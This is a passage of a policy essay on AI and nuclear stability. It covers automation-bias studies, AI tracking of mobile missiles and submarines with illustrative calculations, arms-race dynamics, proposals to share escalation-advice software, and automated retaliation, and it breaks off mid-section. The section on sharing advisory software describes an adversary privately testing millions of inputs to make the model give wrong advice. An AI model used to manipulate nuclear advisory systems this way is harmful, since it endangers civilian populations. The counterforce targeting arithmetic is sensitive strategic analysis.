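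Bad advice is harmless if people ignore it. In the classic experiment on whether they do, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that pointed out problems and recommended responses. When the computer failed to point out a problem, the students using it missed the problem 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without a computer. When the computer recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though their other instruments were reliable and contradicted it.

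Those are large effects, but the participants were students with nothing at stake. Nuclear officers have much more training and reason to be careful. On the other hand, the students could have found the right answer by looking at their instruments, while a president who doubts a prediction about Chinese intentions has nothing so reliable to check.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied how knowledge of AI affects trust in it by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew the least about AI were slightly reluctant to rely on it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. A short training course might therefore make officials more likely to over-rely on AI, but this is a guess, because the study compared people with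 different backgrounds and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public doing a simple task, and people may be warier of algorithms when a decision could kill millions.

Much would also depend on whether one person or a group makes the decision. SIPRI points out that in the United States, Russia and France, one leader can order a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective decision. A group has more chances to reject a bad recommendation, unless all its members have read the same AI briefing.

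People may already have trusted AI too much in a conventional war. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that American officials partly blamed over-reliance on AI for a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. Palantir, which makes the targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings.

The experiments tested language models without human decision-makers, or tested human trust in settings other than nuclear crises. A better test would put experienced officials through the same simulated crisis, give AI advice to a randomly chosen half, and make some of that advice wrong on purpose. It could show whether officials catch the bad advice and whether the good advice changes their minds, though it could not reproduce the fear of a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues call for research on people and models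 working together, and for expert answers to the scenarios in their study.

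## Could AI expose hidden missiles and submarines to a first strike?

A leader's choices in a crisis depend partly on whether the country's nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Most nuclear-armed states rely on hiding theirs on submarines at sea or on large trucks that can leave their bases and scatter. If AI helped a rival find these weapons, waiting out a false alarm or a confused crisis would look much more dangerous.

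### The case that hiding is getting harder

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make the best-known argument, which they summarized in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017). States have protected their nuclear forces by putting them in reinforced silos, hiding them and building many of them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have made silos vulnerable, that better sensors are making weapons harder to hide, and that cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to survive an attack.

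Their evidence on silos is strong. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, simulates an American strike on China's silos and concludes that China should expect none to survive. Private researchers had already found the silo fields in commercial satellite images. AI has little to do with any of this, but the vulnerability of silos leaves states more dependent on hidden missiles and submarines.

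The evidence on hidden forces is less direct. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press point out that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press (2023) adds that AI is helping to pick out hidden and moving targets from background noise. This is evidence that the tools have improved, but it doesn't establish how many launchers anyone could find. Press acknowledges that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure the balance precisely.

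### How AI would look for a launcher

From space, a missile launcher looks much like any other big truck. Radar satellites can see it at night and through clouds, but they produce more images than analysts can study. Image-recognition software could examine them all. Other software could combine a blurry image with a radio signal and vibrations recorded by a sensor near a road, none of which would be convincing alone. A launcher can drive away between satellite passes, but uncrewed aircraft can circle outside a country's airspace for long periods. Press describes how American forces watch an enemy in peacetime to learn its routes and habits, then practice following its patrols. Machine learning is well suited to finding patterns in years of such observations.

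The idea dates back to at least the late 1980s, when, according to Geist and Lohn, an American project tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile launchers with B-2 bombers. More recently, according to *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020), the United States was looking for missiles in countries such as North Korea and Iran, while China mainly wanted to track ships and aircraft.

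False targets are a serious problem. Suppose software examines a million trucks, of which 100 are launchers, and mistakes one ordinary truck in a thousand for a launcher. It would then report about ten false targets for every real one. Combining different sensors helps because an ordinary truck is unlikely to resemble a launcher on all of them.

Finding a missile base is much easier than tracking launchers on the road. Analysts at CSIS used satellite images and other open sources to confirm an undeclared North Korean base that probably holds six to nine intercontinental missiles. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers at garrisons in known locations in peacetime. An attacker who struck without warning would not need to track them. AI that follows launchers on the road therefore matters mostly in a crisis, after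 they have scattered.

### A target that keeps moving

Even an attacker who finds a launcher has to hit it before it drives off. If a truck travels at speed v for a time t after the last sighting, it could be anywhere within a circle of radius vt. The area of that circle is:

A = π(vt)²

Doubling the delay therefore quadruples the area. If one weapon can destroy a launcher within a distance r, the attacker needs at least (vt/r)² weapons. For illustration, the table assumes a truck that drives at 50 kilometers an hour and a weapon that destroys it within 4 kilometers.

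| Minutes since last sighting | Area to cover (square km) | Minimum number of weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 55 | 2 |
| 10 | 218 | 5 |
| 30 | 1,963 | 40 |

The attacker would need more weapons than this if the truck could go anywhere, because circles have to overlap to cover an area completely. But roads and terrain limit where a truck can go, which would reduce the number needed.

AI can shorten only part of the delay between photographing a launcher and hitting it. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to spot the launcher in an image and pass on its location, and a missile takes another 10 minutes to arrive. On the table's assumptions, the attacker needs 40 weapons. If AI cut the 20 minutes to one, the attacker would need only six. Even with instant analysis, the attacker would need five, because the launcher keeps moving while the missile is in the air.

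The attacker could send a missile new coordinates in flight. However, American nuclear weapons generally do not depend on outside signals, partly because an enemy could hack them through that connection.

Geist and Lohn describe a more detailed RAND model, which also accounts for the limits of sensors and image processing. In that model, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton W88 warheads to cover one launcher after a ten-minute flight, or five 100-kiloton W76 warheads. Attacking 100 launchers would take 300 W88s or 500 W76s, if the attacker could find all the launchers at the same time. One or two nuclear cruise missiles per launcher would be enough if fired from nearby. The chance to attack would last only minutes. RAND never published the underlying research, by Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, so outsiders cannot check how much the results depend on its assumptions.

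### Attacking with conventional weapons

In RAND's model, even conventional weapons could destroy launchers if the weapons arrived within a few minutes. Greater accuracy also makes conventional weapons more effective. Press calculates that halving a weapon's typical miss distance lets it destroy the same hardened target with an eighth of the explosive power. He expects conventional weapons to threaten more and more nuclear targets.

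Geist and Lohn consider this especially destabilizing because a government can threaten a conventional attack much more believably than a nuclear one. The threatened state might back down, but it might also use its nuclear weapons before it lost them, or retaliate after a failed attack.

Distance limits the danger. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometers an hour covers only 75 kilometers in five minutes. To reach launchers deep inside Russia or China that quickly, an attacker would need weapons or aircraft already in the country. Distance gives North Korea's launchers less protection because the country is much smaller and has coasts on both sides. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep weapons suited to such an attack a certain distance from mobile launchers.

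A conventional war could also threaten nuclear forces without anyone planning a first strike. According to 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026), North Korea has more than 200 launchers for shorter-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. American and South Korean forces would want to destroy those launchers to protect their own troops and cities. The better AI made them at destroying launchers, the more their attacks might look to Pyongyang like an attempt to take away its nuclear weapons.

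### The launchers that survive

Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. That would be an extraordinary feat, but on average five launchers would survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is:

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

To have even a 50 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.3 percent chance against each one.

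In practice the outcomes would probably be linked, because the attacker would use the same satellites and software against every launcher. Suppose the tracking is equally likely to work well or badly, and the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher is 99 percent if it works well and 91 percent if it works badly. The average is still 95 percent and five launchers still survive on average, but the chance of destroying all 100 rises to about 18 percent. In the extreme case, where the tracking finds either every launcher or none, the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying all 100 and a 5 percent chance of destroying none.

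An attacker could not easily learn beforehand how well its software would find the launchers on the day of a strike. Testing the software on launchers during peacetime patrols would help, but the defender may save its best ways of hiding them for a war.

Analysts disagree about whether five surviving launchers are enough to deter an attack. Press describes optimists who believe that even a small chance of nuclear retaliation would stop almost anyone, and pessimists who reply that deterrence has to work on a desperate leader in the middle of a war. Press adds that missile defenses might now stop the few missiles that survive. Horowitz and colleagues, who are more skeptical than Press, accept that AI could help find nuclear weapons in some circumstances but think it unlikely to change the prospects for a disarming strike very much.

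### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find than missile trucks. Light and radio waves do not travel far in seawater, so searchers mostly have to listen for submarines. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that nuclear submarines are so hard for other submarines to detect that they occasionally collide. Two submarines built to carry nuclear missiles, one British and one French, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

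The ocean is also enormous. If a hunter searches at random for a moving submarine, its chance of detecting it after time t is:

P = 1 − e^(−wst/A)

Here w is the width of the strip that the hunter can hear, s is its speed and A is the area where the submarine might be. The formula implies that a 95 percent chance of detection takes three times as long as covering the area once. American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean. Suppose the area is 20 million square kilometers, and an underwater drone travels at 10 kilometers an hour and can hear a submarine 5 kilometers away on either side. A thousand such drones would need about 25 days to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a particular submarine. If AI doubled the drones' hearing range, they would still need about 12 days.

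The drones would then have to follow the submarine, which can stay underwater for months. Russia's Surrogat drone has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometers, enough to follow a submarine moving at 10 kilometers an hour for about six days. Drones also have to report what they find, which Stefanick warns could reveal their position. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance, so one slow drone usually cannot work out where a submarine is going.

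Better software can't solve every problem in tracking submarines. To track a submarine, a program has to join scattered detections into a path. Stefanick explains that when there are too many false alarms, the program can lose the submarine even with unlimited computing power. AI might reject more of the false alarms, but it cannot recover a sound that never reached the sensor. Passive sonar also cannot reliably distinguish missile submarines from other submarines, according to Finabel (2026), a European military organization.

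Submarines are easier to detect where they have to pass through a narrow stretch of water. Chinese submarines heading for the Pacific often have to use straits such as Miyako, which is about 250 kilometers wide. Stefanick cites a Chinese study estimating that an American seabed array there could detect a slow submarine from 5 to 63 kilometers away, depending on conditions and method. A single line across the strait would therefore take 2 to 25 arrays.

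China and Russia can avoid such passages by keeping their missile submarines in defended seas near home. An attacker then has a smaller area to search, but its hunting submarines are in danger. If the defender's seabed sensors find hunting submarines three times as fast as those submarines find missile submarines, the defender will make the first detection in three cases out of four.

### What recent assessments conclude

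Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for retaliation for at least 20 years, because new sensors and drones will do more to protect submarines than to help hunt them. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It finds that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

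Others expect submarines to become much easier to find. Chen's 2025 report, *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, describes a study from China's defense industry. An essay from City St George's, a London university, suggested the same year that the oceans could become far more transparent by the 2030s. *Transparent Oceans?*, from the Australian National University, looked ahead to the 2050s and warned that hiding submarines might become impossible. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, by Graham and Singer, describes Chinese plans for a five-layer network of sensors from the seabed to space.

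The skeptics have the better case for American submarines over the next decade or so. The main obstacles to finding them are noise, distance and the number of sensors required, and better software does little about any of these. A Chinese sensor network in the western Pacific would threaten the American attack submarines that operate there long before it could track missile submarines across the open ocean. Horowitz (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission, describes China's undersea drones and sensors as a way to offset American advantages in undersea warfare generally.

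Forecasts several decades ahead are less certain, and Chinese submarines are probably easier to find than American ones. The Cold War also gives some reason for caution. Press writes that the United States tracked every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of that period, and that Soviet leaders often did not know how exposed their submarines were. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage over Russia or China. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected in *New Era or New Error?* that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable.

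### Decoys and the fog of war

The side that is hiding can use AI too. Geist, in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), argues that AI may make war more confusing rather than more transparent. He imagines "fog-of-war machines" that would combine fake signals, false images and physical decoys to overwhelm an enemy's sensors. Collecting more data does not help much if some of it has been faked. According to Insight Turkey's review, Geist believes that total awareness is unreachable because reasoning under uncertainty is fundamentally difficult.

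Decoys could greatly increase the number of warheads needed for an attack. If a country had 100 real launchers and 400 convincing decoys, an attacker who could not tell them apart would need 1,500 W88 warheads instead of 300, by RAND's figures. But a decoy may need to produce heat and radio signals and travel with the same escorts as a real launcher, because looking right in a photograph is not enough to make it convincing.

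Press replies that spoofing worked against early algorithms, but AI will get better at spotting subtle differences as it trains on more data. Experts at one RAND workshop were similarly divided. A group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could make tracking possible, while a group that included a prominent AI researcher expected states to fool the AI.

The hiding side has an important advantage because it needs to save only a few weapons, while the attacker has to find nearly all of them. Still, Press notes that even skeptics expect the operators of nuclear forces to become less confident that their weapons would survive. A government cannot test its decoys against an enemy's secret software, so it might remain nervous even if they work very well. Geist himself thinks AI could greatly affect stability even if it never exposes hidden forces.

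States can also dig tunnels or build many hardened shelters, so that an attacker has to hit all of them or guess which are occupied. Press recommends combining mobile weapons with hardened ones, because an attack on the mobile weapons might take long enough to give the rest of the force warning. The Heritage Foundation's *It Is Time to Make the Next Generation of America’s ICBMs Road-Mobile* recommends putting American missiles on trucks because that would make them very hard to target.

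Participants in another RAND workshop proposed attacking the sensors and communications that the tracking AI depends on. That could protect the launchers, but like any attack on a rival's satellites, it would risk escalation.

### Why smaller arsenals are more exposed

The same attack leaves fewer surviving weapons when the arsenal is smaller. The table again assumes that the attack has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others.

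| Launchers | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% |

The real difference would probably be larger. An attacker facing ten launchers could assign more sensors and weapons to each one, which would raise its chance of success against each above 95 percent. Small nuclear powers also tend to have less money for submarines, decoys and shelters. Britain and France rely on submarines but normally have very few at sea, so an enemy that could track even one or two would be a serious threat.

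Lieber and Press conclude that further cuts in nuclear weapons could be dangerous. In the past, equal cuts reduced both the number of targets on each side and the number of weapons that could attack them. But conventional weapons, which nuclear arms agreements do not usually limit, now threaten some of the same targets.

A state that doubts its ability to retaliate may also take more risks with its own AI. Horowitz argues that the more confident states are in their second-strike forces, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation. If a rival uses AI to hunt for a country's missiles, that country could therefore automate more of its nuclear command.

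### Why a system that nearly works can be worse than none

Imagine a government that fears a nuclear attack and is considering striking first. Let q be the chance that its rival is about to attack, W the damage it would suffer if it waited and the rival attacked, and R the damage it would suffer in retaliation if it struck first. If the government cares only about limiting damage to itself, striking first looks better when:

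q × W > R

If a state cannot find its rival's weapons, a first strike destroys almost none of them. Retaliation would then do about as much damage as an attack by the rival, so striking first makes no sense unless such an attack is practically certain. If AI let the state destroy 80 percent of the rival's weapons, retaliation would do only a fifth as much damage as an attack, and striking first would start to look better once the chance of attack passed 20 percent. The rival can work this out too, so it has its own reason to fire before it loses most of its weapons.

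This calculation is crude, since a fifth of W could still mean losing many cities, which most leaders would find unthinkable. But in a severe crisis, two governments that both prefer peace could each come to see striking first as the less terrible option.

This does not confirm Geist and Lohn's suggestion that a nearly effective system might be worse than a perfect one, because a perfect system would make R zero and a first strike tempting at any level of fear. The particular danger of an imperfect system is that its owner might think it was perfect, attack expecting no enemy weapons to survive, and then suffer nuclear retaliation.

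Lieber and Press also see benefits in being able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons. This ability might discourage a weaker state from starting a war or from using nuclear weapons when it was losing one, and it could save lives if deterrence failed. These benefits depend on the weaker state backing down before it comes to believe it must use its weapons or lose them.

Time pressure would make a mistake more likely. A government that wanted to destroy mobile launchers would have only minutes to act, so it would have little time to check whether its AI had found launchers or decoys.

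## Would AI feed an arms race or help rivals reassure each other?

A government that thinks a rival is learning to find its missiles can respond before a crisis by building more missiles, keeping them ready to fire sooner, or developing new ways to deliver warheads. The rival may then do the same. AI could feed this cycle, but it could also slow it by making attacks harder to prepare in secret and compliance with arms treaties easier to check.

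### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives the standard account of why states that want only to be safe may still arm against each other. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A homeowner can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but a navy strong enough to protect Britain's trade could also raid Germany's coast and cut off its colonies, whatever Britain intended.

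The security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when other states can't tell whether a state is preparing to attack or to defend itself.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell them apart** | "Doubly dangerous": arms races and pressure to strike first | A milder dilemma, in which both sides can be fairly safe |
| **Others can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | "Doubly stable" |

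Nuclear weapons change what counts as defense. No state can block a full nuclear attack, but one that can retaliate doesn't need to, so Jervis treats second-strike capability as the equivalent of a strong defense. Both sides can have it at once, and neither has to match every weapon the other builds. Anything that would help a state escape retaliation counts as offensive, including missile defenses for cities and equipment for hunting submarines.

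AI could make both conditions worse. It would help the attacker if it could find hidden missiles. Even if it never became that capable, it could make an attacker's preparations harder to tell from a defender's.

What leaders believe also matters. Jervis argues that defense had the advantage before the First World War, and that Europe would have been much safer if its leaders had understood this. They thought attack was easier, so they raced to arm and then to mobilize. He also thinks ignorance made the 1950s safer, because American and Soviet bombers and missiles were vulnerable and leaders did not realize it. By the same logic, a useless missile-tracking system could start an arms race if everyone feared it, while a working one that nobody suspected would not, though its owner might be tempted to use it.

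### Why software is a hard case

States can count a rival's missile silos by satellite and estimate a missile's range from a test flight, but software that recognizes launchers in photographs has no comparable visible signs. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, point out that an autonomous drone can look the same from outside as a remotely piloted one. A demonstration wouldn't prove what a system can do, because a state could show a weak version to calm a rival or rig an impressive one to frighten it.

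Software can also improve overnight. Jervis argues that when others can recognize offensive weapons, they have time to react, because such weapons take a while to build. The satellites, aircraft and missiles that a tracking system needs still take years to build, so a rival would have some warning, but it couldn't tell how close they were to working together. Perry World House argues that how fast militaries can absorb AI matters more than how fast AI improves, and that absorption is slow. Slow absorption is reassuring about entirely new systems, but less so about upgrades to software that analysts already use.

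The same software may also serve both warning and targeting. Jervis classed warning systems as purely defensive because they don't make a first strike easier. Infrared satellites still fit that description, since they detect a missile only after it has launched, but AI that searches images for launchers leaving their bases does make a first strike easier. A state has a good defensive reason to watch for these movements, which could be the first sign of an attack, but the same images also give it the launchers' locations for targeting.

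Software is difficult to cover in a treaty. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that states need better intelligence or more intrusive monitoring when they cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. To verify limits on AI, inspectors might have to examine the code and training data. Doing so would also show them how to fool the system, so few militaries would allow it.

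### From a research program to a larger arsenal

Geist and Lohn write that Russia and China fear that technology meant for use against a minor nuclear power could mature into a threat to their own forces. If the United States funded software to track North Korea's missile launchers, for example, Chinese planners could see the budget and the new satellites, but not how well the software worked. The missiles they order today may serve for decades, so they would also have to guess how good American tracking will be in 2045. They would have good reason to assume the worst, because China could lose its deterrent if they underestimated the tracking and would waste money if they overestimated it.

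A simple calculation shows how expensive this caution can be. If a state wants S launchers to survive an attack on average, and the attacker has a chance p of destroying each one, the state needs:

N = S / (1 − p)

The table assumes that the state wants 20 survivors.

| Attacker's chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 |
| 80% | 100 |
| 90% | 200 |
| 95% | 400 |

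If planners want 20 launchers to survive an attack and their best guess is that it would destroy 50 percent of them, they need 40. If they prepare for 90 percent losses instead, they will build 200. If their best guess was right, 100 launchers would survive, five times as many as they wanted.

American officials would see an arsenal far larger than retaliation seemed to require, and might conclude that China planned to use it for intimidation. Jervis gives an example of this reasoning from January 1939, when Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Germany was arming to defend itself. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked what more weapons were for. He had good reason to suspect Hitler, but the same inference would be wrong about a state that was arming out of fear. If Washington made that mistake,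 it might spend more on tracking and so confirm China's fears. India might respond to China's new missiles, and Pakistan to India's.

Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a frightened state might also raise the alert level of its weapons, give up a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, or even automate retaliation. Raising the alert level is much faster than building missiles, but it makes a false alarm more dangerous. In 2020 they thought fear of AI was unlikely to lead a state to raise its alert level unless relations between nuclear-armed states were already getting dramatically worse. A state afraid of falling behind might also deploy its own AI before testing it properly.

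An arms race is not inevitable, because states can protect their weapons with decoys, tunnels and quieter submarines, which don't threaten anyone else's weapons. Jervis argued that a state could usually counter a rival's pursuit of a first-strike capability by protecting its own forces, and that this would cost much less than the rival was spending. AI would change that only if it made hiding weapons much more expensive.

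### What Russia and China appear to fear

Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that Russia and China both appeared to believe the United States was trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces. They described a heated debate in Russia's military press over how vulnerable the country was, and said Russian analysts tended to treat current and future American capabilities as a dire threat.

The evidence about China is less direct. Saalman (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, sees China's interest in drone swarms as a sign that it fears that fast, precise American weapons could destroy its command system and even its arsenal. Boulanin and colleagues report that Chinese experts are markedly interested in how AI could threaten missile submarines. These sources show that specialists take the idea seriously, but not how much it influences the officials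 who decide what to build.

Russia and China seem to be developing new weapons mostly because of fears that predate AI. Boulanin and colleagues link the two countries' work on underwater drones and hypersonic glide vehicles, which maneuver at very high speed, to American missile defense and to Conventional Prompt Global Strike, an American effort to hit distant targets quickly with non-nuclear weapons. Drones and glide vehicles are good for getting past interceptors. A state that worried mainly about AI tracking its forces would have more reason to buy decoys and shelters, or to prepare to launch quickly.

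Russia's return to large silo-based missiles fits the fear of tracking better, and Geist and Lohn attribute it to that fear. But large missiles with many warheads can also help overwhelm missile defenses. The Poseidon drone, part of Russia's response to American power, relies on AI because it has to steer itself across an ocean.

AI may have a clearer role in Russia's reaction to the Third Offset Strategy, a 2014 Pentagon plan to keep America's military lead through technologies such as autonomous systems. Boulanin and colleagues cite a report that Russia intended to respond with a wide range of nuclear weapons, much as the United States relied on tactical nuclear weapons in the 1950s to offset larger Soviet armies. In this case Russia's fear is of losing a conventional war, and AI is one of several reasons for it.

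Official statements also emphasize missile defense. In May 2025, Russia and China issued a joint statement on strategic stability that calls Golden Dome, a planned American missile defense system, "deeply destabilizing" (English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). Liang (2025) reports in *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* that the statement also accuses the United States of seeking a first-strike capability. According to China Daily, the two governments complained that Golden Dome would support strikes on missiles before they launch. The statement mentions AI as a subject for further cooperation between Russia and China, according to Interfax (2025).

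Fear of AI could still lie behind some of these complaints, because an attacker has to find missiles before it can strike them on the ground, and AI could help it find them. A government that thought its launchers were easy to find would also have little reason to advertise it. But blaming Washington is convenient for governments that may want more weapons anyway. Missile defense and conventional precision weapons probably explain much more of what Russia and China are building than AI does. Saalman describes AI as mostly enhancing existing systems, which suggests that so far it has mainly made older threats look worse.

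### How AI could reassure

Geist and Lohn also describe how AI could start a "virtuous cycle." If better intelligence made it hard to prepare an attack in secret, each side would have less reason to fear one. America's allies would feel safer too. Denis Healey, a former British defense minister, said that American retaliation needed only 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians, but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. If AI made allies easier to reassure, the United States could keep fewer weapons, and its rivals would have less to fear.

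In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long of MIT suggests another way AI could allow smaller arsenals. If a missile failed at launch, AI could quickly work out whether another one should cover its target, so a country might need to deploy fewer weapons. Long thinks letting AI redesign an attack by itself is risky. A rival might also see a more efficient arsenal as better suited to a first strike.

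Treaty verification is a more practical use. Boulanin and colleagues expect image-recognition software and cheaper satellite images to let more countries check for violations, which only technologically advanced states could once do. The organization that monitors the nuclear test ban is working on machine learning to improve its analysis of seismic signals. Detecting a test should be easier than recognizing a nuclear attack, because the software can learn from more than 2,000 past nuclear tests and a vast number of earthquakes. Mistakes are also less dangerous, since experts can spend weeks checking a suspected violation.

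But software would have few known examples of cheating on arms treaties to learn from, and a cheater could feed it misleading data. Boulanin and colleagues add that people may not trust a result that nobody can explain, and a government accused of cheating would be likely to raise that objection. One group at a RAND workshop proposed that AI could monitor a treaty and rule on violations without any human input, but a nuclear-armed state seems unlikely to accept such a ruling against itself.

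Verification can also run into the security dilemma, because software that counts a rival's launchers could help to target them. But an attacker needs a location that is only minutes old, whereas a clear image every few months is enough for counting. A treaty organization could therefore delay the release of its images by several days, which would keep them useful for counting but make them much less useful for attacking launchers that had since moved.

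### Sharing the algorithm

Geist and Lohn describe "radical transparency," an idea they call highly optimistic, in which a state would give its adversary a copy of the AI it uses for advice about escalation. The adversary could enter a planned move, such as sinking a ship, and see whether the software would recommend a nuclear response. In principle, this could make it almost impossible for either side to blunder into a war by misjudging the other's limits.

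Geist and Lohn acknowledge that an adversary given the software might do everything just short of the threshold, or try to trick the software. They answer that a military should design the system to stay secure even if an enemy steals it, so sharing it might add little danger. They borrow this principle from cryptography, but the comparison is imperfect. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows the method because the key is still secret. An enemy with a full copy of an advisory model could privately test millions of inputs until it found one that produced the wrong advice.

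The adversary would also have to believe that it had received the version in use, that nobody would update it the next day, and that the president would follow its advice. Even an exact copy might be a poor guide, since language models in simulated crises have often given different answers to the same question. Sharing test results or general rules for how leaders use AI would reveal less but be safer and easier to agree on.

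The virtuous cycle also depends on demanding conditions. Geist and Lohn say all sides would need equal access to intelligence and analysis, because a state that fell behind would feel exposed and grow more suspicious. Rivals' intentions would have to be genuinely benign, and officials' confidence in the whole intelligence system, including the parts without AI, would have to be justified.

AI might help with equal access. Saalman found a widespread view among East Asian experts that AI could be an equalizer for weaker states. But good analysis also needs satellites and other sensors, which poorer states may lack. AI can do less to help with benign intentions, because it can provide evidence of them but cannot create them. Even that evidence may be unclear, since a state's preparations to defend itself may look much like preparations to attack. Confidence can also be harmful when the other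 conditions fail. Geist and Lohn warn that a state that trusted its ability to predict escalation might take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

Nuclear diplomacy has gone badly in the past two years, but the disagreements are so deep that they are hard to blame on AI. Perry World House attributes the failure to extend the New START treaty largely to the war in Ukraine and to American worries about China's nuclear buildup. In May 2026, a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, even after its chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles.

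Governments have invested in weapons and defenses. President Trump announced Golden Dome in January 2025. In March 2026, President Macron said France would enlarge its arsenal and do more to protect other European states. China tested a missile over the Pacific in July, its third such test since the 1980s. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the United States, Russia and China are upgrading their arsenals to fill "perceived nuclear deterrence gaps" while racing to add AI to their conventional forces and nuclear command systems.

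These events look like a security dilemma, but they are weak evidence that AI caused it. Hostile relations could explain both the new weapons and the rush to adopt AI, and China's buildup was well under way before today's most capable AI models existed. Still, AI could be influencing secret plans for weapons that will not appear for another decade, so these events don't rule out a role for AI.

They do more damage to hopes of a virtuous cycle in the near future. France is enlarging its arsenal partly to reassure its neighbors, whereas the cycle depends on reassuring allies with fewer weapons. In May 2026, Russia and China again said that Golden Dome threatened strategic stability and called Washington irresponsible for not working on a replacement for New START, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026). Governments this suspicious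 of each other are unlikely to share the software that advises their leaders. But nobody has tried the idea, so it has not failed in practice.

The end of New START makes AI-assisted monitoring both more useful and less reassuring. The treaty provided for inspections and regular data exchanges, though inspections had stopped years before it expired. Each side now depends more on its own satellites and analysts. Better software could keep them from overestimating each other's forces, but they no longer have agreed limits to compare the numbers with or inspectors to check what the software finds.

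Perry World House thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other kinds of arms control. Concern about AI has already led to modest progress, and companies' testing practices are partly public, so governments could refer to those practices without revealing secret programs. The Arms Control Association is less optimistic, because nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how to put human control into practice.

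Even a firm promise of human control would not limit AI that searches for missiles. Participants in one of Geist and Lohn's workshops suggested limiting the sensors that such AI depends on. For example, a treaty could restrict surveillance drones near a rival's missile bases, and the rival could check for itself whether any drones were there.

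## Would automatic retaliation strengthen deterrence or make war more likely?

A state can hide its missiles well and still fear that a first strike would kill everyone with the authority to launch them. Automatic retaliation would remove that weakness, but fewer people would be able to stop a mistaken launch.

### The case for certainty

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that American leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive in only six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles might destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed them. If Russia or China thought it could strike faster than the president could react, the threat of retaliation might no longer deter it.

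Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in peacetime which response fits which kind of attack. AI would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and send the order. Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI often fails, and they list this proposal last of four options. The other three are building forces that can better survive an attack, striking first when an attack seems imminent, and putting rivals under the same time pressure until they negotiate. They care more about the shrinking time to respond to an attack than about which option the United States picks.

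Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike seem to remove most of the need for automatic retaliation. One objection is that relying on them means accepting many American deaths before responding. But an automatic launch would not stop incoming warheads, so it could save those people only by deterring the attack, which survivable forces also do. Authorizing lower commanders in advance to retaliate can also make killing the president pointless, while leaving people in charge. Automation therefore adds most for a state that has neither survivable forces nor officers it trusts with that authority.

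### Tying one's hands

Automation might also make other nuclear threats more believable. Suppose a country threatens a nuclear strike if its rival defends an ally. If the rival can retaliate, carrying out the threat would be close to suicide, so the rival may doubt the threat and defend the ally anyway.

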